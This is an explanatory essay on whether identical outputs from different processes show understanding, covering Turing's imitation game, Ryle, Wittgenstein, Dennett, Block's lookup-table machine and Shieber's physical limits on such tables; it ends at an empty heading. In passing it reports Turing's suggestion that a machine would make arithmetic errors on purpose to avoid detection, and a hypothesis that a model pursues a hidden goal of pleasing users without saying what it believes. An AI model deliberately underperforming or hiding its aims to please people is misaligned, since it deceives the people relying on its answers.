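# Same Outputs, Different Processes: When Does Resemblance Show Understanding?

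## What does it mean to get the same output by a different process?

Two systems can give the same answers to the same questions by different processes, meaning different steps and internal states between input and output. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both give 12 for 7 + 5, but the calculator works in binary with transistors, while the child counts on from 7 or simply remembers. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that a system that answers as well as a person who understands must understand too, while others hold that it depends on the system's process. Descartes thought that language could reveal intelligence, and doubted that a machine could ever master it. The mathematician Alan Turing gave the dispute its modern form in 1950, and language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have made it a practical matter.

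### Two programs that add

Two programs can produce the same sums of whole numbers by different processes. One uses the method children learn at school. It lines the numbers up in columns, adds the rightmost digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries any ten into the next column and moves left until the columns run out. The other uses a lookup table, in which its programmer has stored the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, a million entries. It finds the right entry and prints it without doing any adding. The philosopher Ned Block built a famous argument on a conversational version of such a table.

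Given 457 + 268, either program prints 725. They agree on all million pairs of numbers up to 999, so a person who sees only questions and answers in that range cannot tell them apart. Larger numbers would reveal the difference, because the table has no entry for 1000 + 1, while the carrying program can handle as many columns as it has room for. The programmer could enlarge the table, but covering every pair of numbers up to five digits long takes ten billion entries. Time is a subtler clue. The carrying program takes a step for each column, so it slows down as the numbers get longer, while the table program needs about as long for 999 + 999 as for 1 + 1.

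Errors are even more revealing about the process. If the carrying program loses the carry out of the tens column, it prints 625 instead of 725 for 457 + 268, and every other sum that needs that carry is also too small by 100. A damaged entry in the table makes only one sum wrong, and the error can be any size.

Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, describes how psychologists use clues of this kind to study people, whose inner steps they cannot watch directly. The time a procedure takes and the mistakes it makes are by-products of how it works. If a device takes steadily longer over 9 × 1, 9 × 2 and 9 × 3, it may be multiplying by repeated addition. People who forget to carry when they are overtaxed are probably working column by column, and somebody picturing an abacus would make different mistakes. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*,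 reports that researchers made sense of children's seemingly random subtraction mistakes by working out a large number of detailed rules that would produce them. Such clues are not proof, because a programmer could make the table program pause longer over longer numbers.

### Levels of description and degrees of equivalence

The neuroscientist David Marr supplied a vocabulary for such cases. He held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the device works out and why that is the right thing to work out. A cash register adds, and adding suits a shop because the order in which goods reach the till should not change the bill. The algorithmic level covers the notation and the procedure, which depend on each other. For example, the school method of carrying works for Arabic numerals but not for Roman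 ones. The hardware level covers the physical materials that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil and a till full of transistors may follow the same right-to-left procedure in different materials. The two adding programs, by contrast, can run on the same laptop but use different algorithms.

Historical calculators differ in more than one of these respects at once. Dawson compares Charles Babbage's difference engine, which held numbers in base ten on columns of gears, with a 1971 electronic desk calculator that worked in binary. Babbage's machine added by first combining the odd-numbered columns with the even-numbered ones and then the even with the odd, which differs from the method taught in schools. Both machines count as calculators because they give the same answers to the same questions.

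Pylyshyn calls the two kinds of match weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, running on the same basic operations. The two adders are only weakly equivalent between 0 and 999, and beyond that range they are neither weakly nor strongly equivalent.

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a purer case. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and gives back 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One rule that fits is

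(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

A second rule has the same product but ends by adding (2n − n) instead of n. Since 2n − n equals n, both rules give the same answer for every input, and comparing answers can't distinguish them. But a machine that follows the second rule passes through states that the first rule never calls for. Buller counts two procedures as strongly equivalent only if their intermediate states can be paired one to one so that paired states always lead to paired states. Testing too few inputs can also mislead, because the product is zero for inputs 1 to 5, and anyone who tested only those would conclude that the computer merely repeats its input.

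The basic operations matter as well as the algorithm. A lookup program needs a machine that can fetch an item directly by its name or address. The theoretical machine that Turing described in the 1930s reads a tape one square at a time and has no such operation. It could imitate one by moving along the tape until it reached the right entry, but then the time would depend on where the entry was, and fetching would itself be a procedure. Pylyshyn uses the term functional architecture for the operations and resources that a system can use without any such procedure. Identifying them in people is hard, and his 1984 chapter offers no necessary and sufficient conditions for doing so. An operation that shows signs of intermediate steps is not basic, but one without such signs may not be basic either. Even the carrying program has to get 7 + 8 = 15 from somewhere, perhaps from a small table of single-digit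 sums, so how different the two adders are depends partly on how finely one describes them.

### What understanding is, and what shows it

A difference in process bears on both what understanding consists in (the constitutive question) and what gives good reason to believe it is present (the evidential question). Writers on the subject often confuse the two questions.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) contrasts having a cold with being fluent in Italian. A cold is caused by a hidden germ. Coughing is good evidence of a cold, but a boy who wants to stay home from school can cough without having one. Fluency seems different. If a man has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only faking fluency, because talking like that is what fluency is. On Shieber's account, philosophers who accept conversation as enough to establish intelligence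 think of intelligence as being like fluency, while those who deny that conversation could establish it think of it as being like a cold.

Answering the constitutive question does not settle the evidential one. If being able to add consists in following a general rule, the table program cannot add, but outputs might still be excellent evidence of the ability. A program that correctly adds a thousand random pairs of fifty-digit numbers is almost certainly following some general rule, since a table of all such pairs would need about 10^100 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If being able to add instead consists only in giving the right sums, the process is no longer part of the definition, but it can still be evidence. A hundred right answers leave some doubt about the next one, and reading the program's code may be the best way to remove it.

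A perfect description of behaviour does not always explain much about what produces it. Pylyshyn's essay *What is Cognitive Science?* describes an unknown box that sends out electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, but the order flips after a certain longer sequence. Anybody could write a program that reproduces this pattern, but they would learn almost nothing about the box. The box transmits English words in Morse code, where two dots stand for i and one dot for e, so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent German instead, the pattern would vanish even though the wiring had not changed.

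Current work on AI takes up both questions. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, give the constitutive answer that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished product is only a trace of it. On that view, no match of outputs could be enough. They still find Pylyshyn's strong equivalence too strict for comparing brains with computers, and instead ask for a match on seven broad features of the activity, including trial and revision and a response to feedback from the material. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, ask the evidential question of when a match between a model's behaviour and people's justifies treating the model as an explanation of human cognition. They argue that a good fit is not enough, and that researchers also have to state how a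 model's outputs correspond to human measures, choose tasks on which rival theories disagree, and compare several models. Someone could accept this advice and reject Richardson and colleagues' account of intelligence, or the reverse.

Understanding is also not the same as intelligence or consciousness, though the literature sometimes uses the words interchangeably. To understand is always to understand something, such as a sentence, a proof or how a lock works. Intelligence is a more general capacity for solving problems, so a highly intelligent person may understand no Italian. Consciousness is having experiences, and whether understanding requires it is disputed.

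### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test of outputs comes from Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with them, and has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he restated the game with a digital computer in the man's role and a man in the woman's. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

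The questions in Turing's imitation game can be about anything. In one example, the question is to add 34957 and 70764, and the answer, given after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing didn't comment on the error, but it is exactly what you get if you forget to carry from the tens to the hundreds. He later said that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. Pauses and errors help distinguish a program that carries from a lookup table, but a machine can also imitate them.

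Turing meant success in the game to be sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. He considered the objection that a machine might play badly because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Shieber and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) both read him as giving a "sufficient condition", though Turing did not use that phrase. The OECS entry on the test adds that a condition that is sufficient but not necessary cannot be a definition. In a 1952 BBC broadcast quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing declined to define thinking, saying that if he had to, he could offer little more than that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head.

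Turing addressed understanding more directly in a remark about oral examinations. He noted that examiners already play the imitation game, without the second player, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He granted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but did not think it had to be solved before his question could be answered.

Dawson objects that the test can establish only weak equivalence. It establishes even less, because the interrogator judges only whether a person might have produced a few minutes of conversation. In a 1972 version, psychiatrists interviewed paranoid patients and a program called PARRY by teletype. PARRY kept running values for fear, anger and mistrust, which shaped its replies. Forty practising psychiatrists then read the transcripts and did no better than chance at telling the patients from the program.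 This result leaves open whether anything in a paranoid patient works as PARRY did.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers. It works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one run of the computation, called a forward pass, the model takes in the tokens so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around it then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling, adds it to the text and starts another pass, often reusing some stored results from earlier passes. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers can ask a question many times and compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of human answers. To set the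 adjustable numbers, developers train the network on enormous quantities of text. An automatic procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and use tools.

Nobody has to write an adding procedure into such a model. Training favours the right next token however the network reaches it, so a model that answers 105721 may be carrying digits, recalling a stored sum, or using a method not taught in schools. Turing wanted to allow for machines like this, and wrote in 1950 that engineers might build one that works without being able to describe satisfactorily how it operates, because their method was largely experimental.

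## Could the right behaviour be all there is to understanding?

If nobody knows which process a language model uses to answer a question, it matters whether the process has any bearing on understanding. Some philosophers hold that it bears on understanding only through its effects on behaviour. On their view, to understand something just is to behave in the right ways, or to be able to, so the right behaviour is more than evidence of understanding. This is an answer to the constitutive question, and part of its appeal is that people could find out whether someone understands without looking inside their head.

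### Understanding as a disposition

In *The Concept of Mind*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the dogma of the ghost in the machine. The dogma, which he traced to Descartes, is that hidden events in a person's private mind cause what the body does. One of his examples is a clown who trips on purpose and makes much the same movements as a clumsy man. According to the dogma, the clown is clever because a hidden act of thinking accompanies the tumble. Ryle replied that the spectators admire the tumble itself, as an exercise of skill, and that a skill is not an extra event that a camera missed. A hidden act would explain little anyway, because someone would still have to say what made that act intelligent rather than stupid.

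According to Ryle, a skill is a disposition, meaning that it consists in what someone would do under various conditions. Glass is brittle even if nothing ever hits it, because it would shatter if something did. Brittleness shows itself in more or less one way, but knowledge and belief can do so in indefinitely many. If a skater insists that the ice will bear his weight but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle, he doubts that the ice will hold.

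A single performance therefore cannot settle whether someone understands. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises from which it follows. A soldier who hits the bull's eye may have been lucky. To find out, Ryle would look at his other shots, his past record and the advice he gives his neighbour. He wrote that such an inquiry is "not into causes" but into capacities, skills and habits. He did not think every reliable habit was intelligent. A drilled recruit repeats the same movements, whereas a mountaineer on icy rocks adjusts each step based on the earlier ones.

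On this account, the evidence against understanding is further behaviour. Spectators put a drunk chess player's brilliant move down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he cannot say what threat he was facing. Similarly, Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss models that do well on a standard set of test questions but fail on trivially altered versions. They conclude that such success does not reflect real competence. Ryle could agree without mentioning the model's inner workings, because on his view a model that fails the altered questions lacks some of the dispositions that make up understanding. But he would have to reject the claim that a model which passed every such variation might still fail to understand because of how it computed its answers.

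The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, compares Ryle's dispositions to a bank balance. Customers can learn from a statement what the bank will do, such as honour payments up to a certain amount and hand out cash from its machines, without knowing how it keeps its records. It would be silly to search the vaults for an overdrawn customer's box of "anti-cash". But a bank can spell out all its dispositions towards a customer, and Ryle never tried to do the same for vanity or wit. He also said almost nothing about how brains give people their dispositions, and Dennett thinks this left real puzzles unsolved. Ryle had trouble explaining silent thought as well. Rodin's Thinker just sits there, and his posture fits many different trains of thought. Ryle allowed that people talk to themselves silently, but not all thinking is talking, and he was not entirely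 satisfied with any of his later papers on the problem.

### Understanding as an ability

Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a related view by asking what happens when somebody suddenly understands. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and then says he can go on. The watcher may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or simply written 41 with nothing particular in mind. Wittgenstein argued that none of these events is the understanding itself. The formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it, and another person could continue the series without it. He compared the word "understand" to "can" and "is able to", and advised readers not to think of understanding as a mental process at all.

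He did not deny that people have flashes of insight. But the circumstances, such as the watcher's training in algebra, are what justify saying that the watcher understood when the formula came to him. A feeling of understanding can also be mistaken. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a pupil taught to add 2 does so correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists he is going on in the same way. His answers count against his having understood the instruction, however confident he feels. Like Buller's number example, they also show how little a finite run of right answers proves.

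Wittgenstein was wary of treating understanding as a state of some apparatus in the mind or brain that explains what a person does. If it were, he noted, there ought to be two ways to check for it, by examining how the apparatus is built and by watching what it does. Teachers use only the second, judging whether a pupil understands by what the pupil does.

### Martians, robots and the intentional stance

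In 1976 the British philosopher Michael Dummett applied this way of thinking to a Martian who learns a human language and a robot that behaves in all the ways essential to a speaker. He held that people could credit either of them with implicit knowledge of what the language means "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different from a human's. Block quotes the passage in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*.

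Dummett may have meant only that equally good behaviour is equally good evidence, which would answer the evidential question. Block reads him as making a stronger claim, that having a mental state is a matter of actual and potential behaviour, so inner processing matters only where it affects that behaviour. Block sees some truth in this, because it would be prejudice to call Martians unintelligent merely for processing information differently. On either reading, a lot depends on what counts as "essential". A robot that chats well for five minutes may still lack much of what speakers can do, and for Dummett such a gap would count against it.

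Dennett, who had studied under Ryle, developed the best-known later version of the idea. He pointed out that people can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics, or from its design, as they do when they set an alarm clock. They can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can't calculate its electrical states, but can expect it to notice a threat to its queen and respond. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and across a wide range of situations really has beliefs.

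One worry is that beliefs would then exist only in an observer's interpretation. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. Dennett answered that this predicts nothing about the lectern that people didn't already know. His 1991 article *Real Patterns* added a test. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every detail. His example is a picture of 900 dots in alternating black and white blocks, with some dots changed at random. "Alternating blocks, except for these dots" is shorter than a list of all 900, provided there aren't too many exceptions. He argued that beliefs and desires summarise a huge number of bodily movements in the same way, so a statement about what someone believes can be true even if no separate item in the brain corresponds to the belief.

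Dennett's test also gives grounds for not attributing beliefs to a system. If the system behaves so erratically that listing the exceptions takes as long as listing the behaviour, there is no pattern for beliefs to capture. If a simple description of its design predicts its behaviour just as well, as with the alarm clock, talk of beliefs adds nothing. But two different sets of beliefs might fit someone's behaviour equally well, and Dennett accepted that there might then be no fact about which was right.

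### Wants, beliefs and perfect actors

The most influential objection to defining mental states by behaviour, from the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, is that what a person does also depends on her other beliefs and desires. In Block's example, a behaviourist might say that wanting an ice cream cone is a disposition to take one when it is offered. But a person who wants the cone will take it only if she doesn't suspect that it is axle grease offered as a joke, and only if she doesn't care more about not having to return the favour. Similarly, a student who understands a question will answer it only if she wants to and believes that the examiner is serious.

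One reply is to define mental states together instead of one at a time. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire this way. To desire something, on his account, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. An observer then ascribes a whole set of beliefs and desires to a whole pattern of behaviour. This deals with the ice cream cone example, but different sets of mental states might still produce the same pattern.

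The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors, the "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to wince, groan or admit to it. If they are possible, someone can be in pain without being disposed to behave that way. Other perfect actors might feel nothing and still behave exactly like people in pain, so the disposition does not guarantee pain either. Paralysis supports part of this argument, because a paralysed person can be in pain and show none of the usual signs.

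### From dispositions to capacities

Block noticed that these objections do much less damage to a behavioural account of intelligence than to one of pain. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. A disposition to behave intelligently is not necessary for intelligence, because a machine could be intelligent but act stupid if it believed that acting intelligently was against its interests. It is much harder to imagine a being with no intelligence that behaves intelligently. A person who feels no pain can groan as if in pain, but the unintelligent being would have to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said, and it seems that only an intelligent being could do that. The standard objections therefore leave open that the right behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, which is all Turing had claimed for his game.

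Block went on to repair the necessary condition too, by replacing dispositions with capacities. A disposition amounts roughly to a list of statements of the form "if input i occurs, the system produces output o". For a capacity, each statement has an extra condition:

if the system is in internal state s and input i occurs, it produces output o.

In people, s includes suitable beliefs and desires and a working body. A spy who hides her Italian and an Italian speaker paralysed by illness both lack the disposition to answer in Italian but keep the capacity. Similarly, a chatbot trained to refuse questions about explosives may still be capable of answering them. But s must have limits. Block remarks that Jimmy Carter did not have the capacity to bear children merely because surgeons might have given him a womb. By the same reasoning, a model that could learn Italian from another month of training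 does not yet understand it.

The improved theory defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Perfect actors, paralysed people and unusual desires are no longer counterexamples. A strict behaviourist might object that the theory should not include internal states, but Block was willing to allow them because he wanted to show that the theory fails even with this concession. His counterexample is a lookup-table machine that has the capacity but, he argues, no intelligence.

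The theory is less secure for understanding than for intelligence, because an intelligent person can prepare in advance to fake an understanding of something in particular. Block mentions somebody who memorises replies in Chinese but understands only English. Anyone who equates understanding with the ability to respond must either find something this person cannot do or accept that, with enough replies memorised, he understands Chinese.

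### Beliefs and goals in language models

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and compare two theories of what having them requires. Interpretationists, among whom they count Dennett, look only at behaviour. On this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a system believes that it is raining only if it has an internal state that represents rain and plays the right part in producing its behaviour.

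An interpretationist needs actions to interpret, and a sceptic may say that producing text hardly counts as action. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a human who could act only through text might obviously still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. After playing the responder, an early version of ChatGPT made higher offers as proposer. The GPT-4 version did not, though it asked for less as responder after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests planning, but the evidence is weak. The record of the earlier game is part of the text that the model continues, so it could have shifted the model's answers without any plan.

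Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, provide better evidence. They split a task into parts, work across many files, run tests and change their approach when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still see three complications. Users set the agents' goals, though this is a weak objection because employees also pursue goals set by others. Agents often begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, although developers now give some of them stored notes. Finally, an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork, because several stages of training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all influence it at once.

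Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to say what the model is trying to do. One reply is that every conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. This works only if behaviour is steady within each conversation. Another reply is that the model has a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. This needs independent support, because almost any set of answers will fit some hidden goal. Such support could be evidence that the answers change systematically with what users seem to want to hear. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and suggest testing whether a model's strategies in games stay the same when the prompt changes.

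The two theories can disagree about the same model. If a model's plans become incoherent whenever someone rewords the task, an interpretationist will deny that it has lasting beliefs and goals, even if it represents the world in great detail. If a model behaved consistently without any such representations, only the interpretationist would credit it with beliefs and goals. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the question more easily, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. But representationalists would also have a problem if the model's representations did not steadily guide its behaviour.

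### Taking behaviour at face value

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest conclusion, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from the observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". They argue that anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean, and that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it. They also argue that whatever knows things has beliefs, and that whatever answers questions has intentions and goals, because answering is an action. They see no need to settle what understanding is first, since biologists could find frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog, and the way to learn whether someone speaks Mandarin is to have Mandarin speakers talk to them.

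Cappelen and Dever say explicitly that behaviour is evidence of mental states and does not constitute them, so their view is not behaviourism, though it may sound like it. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, he is probably the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation does not change that. They think that imaginary machines that talk but have no minds do not weaken their case either. Their argument therefore addresses the evidential question, and the mere possibility of perfect actors or a lookup table cannot refute it.

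Judging understanding by behaviour depends on how well people can tell what has a mind. Cappelen and Dever put their accuracy at well over 99 per cent, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. But that record comes from people, animals and household objects, none of them trained on vast amounts of human writing. ELIZA, a 1960s program that chose its replies by spotting keywords, did fool some people. Cappelen and Dever answer that it never fooled them for long, and that people have by now talked to current models far more. Block was more cautious. The secretary of ELIZA's creator asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private, and Block thought that a more complex program without intelligence might fool almost anyone. Long experience with chatbots is reassuring only if it would have allowed people to detect a mindless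 one by now.

Cappelen and Dever accept that further evidence could overturn their conclusion, but they don't think the known errors do. They discuss a finding that GPT-4 correctly answered 79 per cent of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33 per cent when the question gave the mother's name and asked for her child. They reply that people often can't recall a fact in reverse either. When ChatGPT invented a record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it may have been so strongly inclined to answer that it could not reject a question with a false assumption. Explanations like these are easy to produce, and if one were always available, no error could count against understanding. Cappelen and Dever's example of a safecracker suggests a limit. If he opens mechanical and digital locks but never biometric ones, it is better to credit him with a narrower skill than opening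 locks in general. Likewise, a model's errors would be evidence against understanding if some narrower ability explained its successes and failures better.

Findings about a model's process matter less to people who think the right behaviour is enough for understanding. Cappelen and Dever argue that a speaker can follow the rules of grammar because other people correct her mistakes, even if nothing in her head applies those rules when she talks. Failing to find reasoning steps inside a model would therefore not prove that it cannot reason. To argue from a model's process that it doesn't understand, a sceptic would have to name a feature, show that nothing can understand without it, and show that language models lack it.

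## Can a machine converse sensibly about anything and understand nothing?

Block's counterexample to the behavioural theory is a machine that looks up its replies in a table, as the table program looks up sums. He thinks anyone who learns how it works will see that it has no thoughts, and so understands none of the conversation.

### How the machine works

Block starts with all the strings of sentences that a person could type, one after another, in an hour or less. English has a finite number of words, so the number of these strings is also finite, though enormous. Most of them make no sense as conversations. Block calls a string sensible if at least one of the two speakers always makes a reasonable contribution. What is reasonable depends on what came before, so a nonsensical reply is sensible if the first speaker has asked to hear some nonsense.

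A large and clever team of programmers with plenty of time and money could, in principle, list every sensible string. To make the replies convincing, they might give them all one personality. Block suggests writing what his Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her down at a teletype and asked her silly questions. Once the programmers have recorded the strings on tape, their work is finished.

An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up, and a longer test would only require longer strings.

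The programmers can save a lot of tape by storing a tree instead. The tree has one branch for each remark the interrogator might open with, and the programmers attach a single reply to each branch. Below that reply, the tree branches again for everything the interrogator might say next, and so on. Each point in the tree belongs to only one conversation, so the programmers can choose a reply that fits everything said so far.

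The machine also has to pause for as long as a person would. The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that Aunt Bertha would probably need longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He therefore has the table store a time for every character of every reply.

Block thinks the same method could control a robot. If its eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, only a finite number of picture sequences can reach it in an hour, and the programmers could store a movement for each. The argument therefore applies to behaviour in general as well as to typed conversation.

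### What the machine is meant to prove

Block uses the name psychologism for the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do or would do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all. He offers the machine as an example of the unintelligent system, writing that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and crediting the programmers with all the intelligence in its replies.

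Block argues only that at least one kind of process rules intelligence out. He leaves open how many other kinds allow it, so his Martians still count as intelligent. One designer might build a machine that draws inferences directly from English sentences, while another might build one that first translates them into a logical notation. Block sees no reason to deny intelligence to either design. By the same standard, someone who argues that a language model lacks intelligence because it works differently from a brain must also show that its process is one of those that rule intelligence out.

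Block rejects the objection that every program's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He argues that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is not her parents'. But if his table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation.

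Another objection is that Block has simply given the word "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by what someone says and does. Block answers with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and continues this way, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Jones looks like a genius until people learn that he is using a trick from a comic book. The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story was true. People who stop admiring Jones's chess have not changed what they mean by "genius", because the ordinary concept already allows a performance to be misleading.

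The comparison is not exact. Jones is more like a two-way radio, because the grandmasters see each move and respond to it, whereas the people who wrote the table's replies never hear the interrogator. Block therefore accepts that his machine has a capacity to reply that a radio lacks. He thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is too simple, since it only finds a match and types what comes next, and not just because its replies are borrowed. If an identical table came into existence by a cosmic accident, it would reflect nobody's intelligence and would still be unintelligent.

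He says that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it would make paper clips alive, which you can do without having a better definition. That is a fair defence of a counterexample, but it offers little help with systems that do much more than look things up and much less than a person does.

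### How big the table would be

Block considers the objection that no such machine could exist. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, as he says arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them are meaningful and that an hour's conversation contains 100. The number of possible strings is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller, because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^50 = 10^750 complete conversations, which is still far too many. McDermott lets the interrogator type longer remarks, of up to 500 characters, made mostly from 10,000 common words. By his estimate, this gives more than 10^367 possible remarks at each turn, and so more than 10^18,000 conversations of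 50 turns.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists usually offered their theory as an account of what the concept of intelligence means, and a single coherent counterexample refutes such an account even if nobody could build the machine. He argues that the machine also counts against the theory if it is offered as a law of human psychology. Limits on storage come from physics, so the machine could exist in a world with different physics and the same human psychology.

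He also thought that programmers might make the machine much smaller. They could restrict it to the 850 words of Basic English, let Aunt Bertha get bored and ramble, or add some of ELIZA's tricks. McDermott objects that such changes may alter what kind of program it is. For example, a program could store the interrogator's name once and insert it wherever needed, instead of having a separate branch for every possible name. It would then be doing more than finding a match. A program small enough to exist might no longer strike everybody as obviously unintelligent.

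A language model that can converse for an hour on any topic is too small to be an exhaustive table. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download, have about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, these take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Block's interrogator might begin with any of 10^15 remarks, so such a model could not store even one bit for each. A model a thousand times larger would have 16 bits for each opening remark and nothing left for the rest of the conversation.

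The model may still have memorised a great deal, since the same 1.6 × 10^13 bits could hold the plain text of about three million books. People also ask some of the 10^15 possible questions far more often than others, so a model could answer the common ones largely from memory and use more general methods for the rest. The calculation therefore can't show how a model produced any particular answer, which is why researchers worry about test items that appeared in its training data.

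### How long a real table could last

The computer scientist Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks how long a conversation a table could handle if it had to obey the laws of physics. His answer is

t = log₂(αr³) / β,

where t is the time in seconds and r is the radius of the table's storage in light-seconds, a light-second being the distance light travels in a second. The constant α is the amount of information that fits into space, and β is the rate at which people produce information when they talk.

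He sets α at about 4.76 × 10^131 bits per cubic light-second, or one bit in every Planck volume (a region about 10^-35 metres across), which he calls a gross overestimate. This figure includes the factor 4π/3 for the volume of a sphere. He sets β at about 16.7 bits per second, assuming that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits. The formula contains a logarithm because each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations. Each extra second therefore makes the table about 100,000 times larger.

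Shieber first lets the table fill the universe, with a radius of about 2.18 × 10^17 light-seconds. It can then hold about 5 × 10^183 bits. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 610, and dividing by 16.7 bits per second gives about 37 seconds of conversation, or 120 words. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider on his estimate, the table would cover only 0.6 seconds more.

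Even that table would be useless, because a signal would take billions of years to get from its edge to its centre. If the signal has to arrive before the test ends, the longest conversation a table could cover falls to about 27 seconds, whatever the age of the universe. A table with a radius of one mile could cover 23 seconds at the same impossible density, and less than 6 seconds at a terabit per cubic centimetre. By the same formula, the memory of a trillion-parameter language model could hold a table for less than 3 seconds of conversation, or about nine words.

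Shieber concludes that the bound is too short for anything worth calling a Turing test. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he stresses that he assumes nothing beyond the laws of physics. This is slightly exaggerated, since β comes from measurements of English and speaking speed. But the result hardly depends on these measurements, because halving β would only double the time.

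None of this shows that Block's machine is logically impossible. Block suggested that if matter were infinitely divisible, the machine's tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that, under current physics, any region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides. This rules out Block's suggestion in the actual universe, but his main argument didn't depend on it. Shieber accepts that such a machine is conceivable, and that passing a Turing test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

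### The Turing test as an interactive proof

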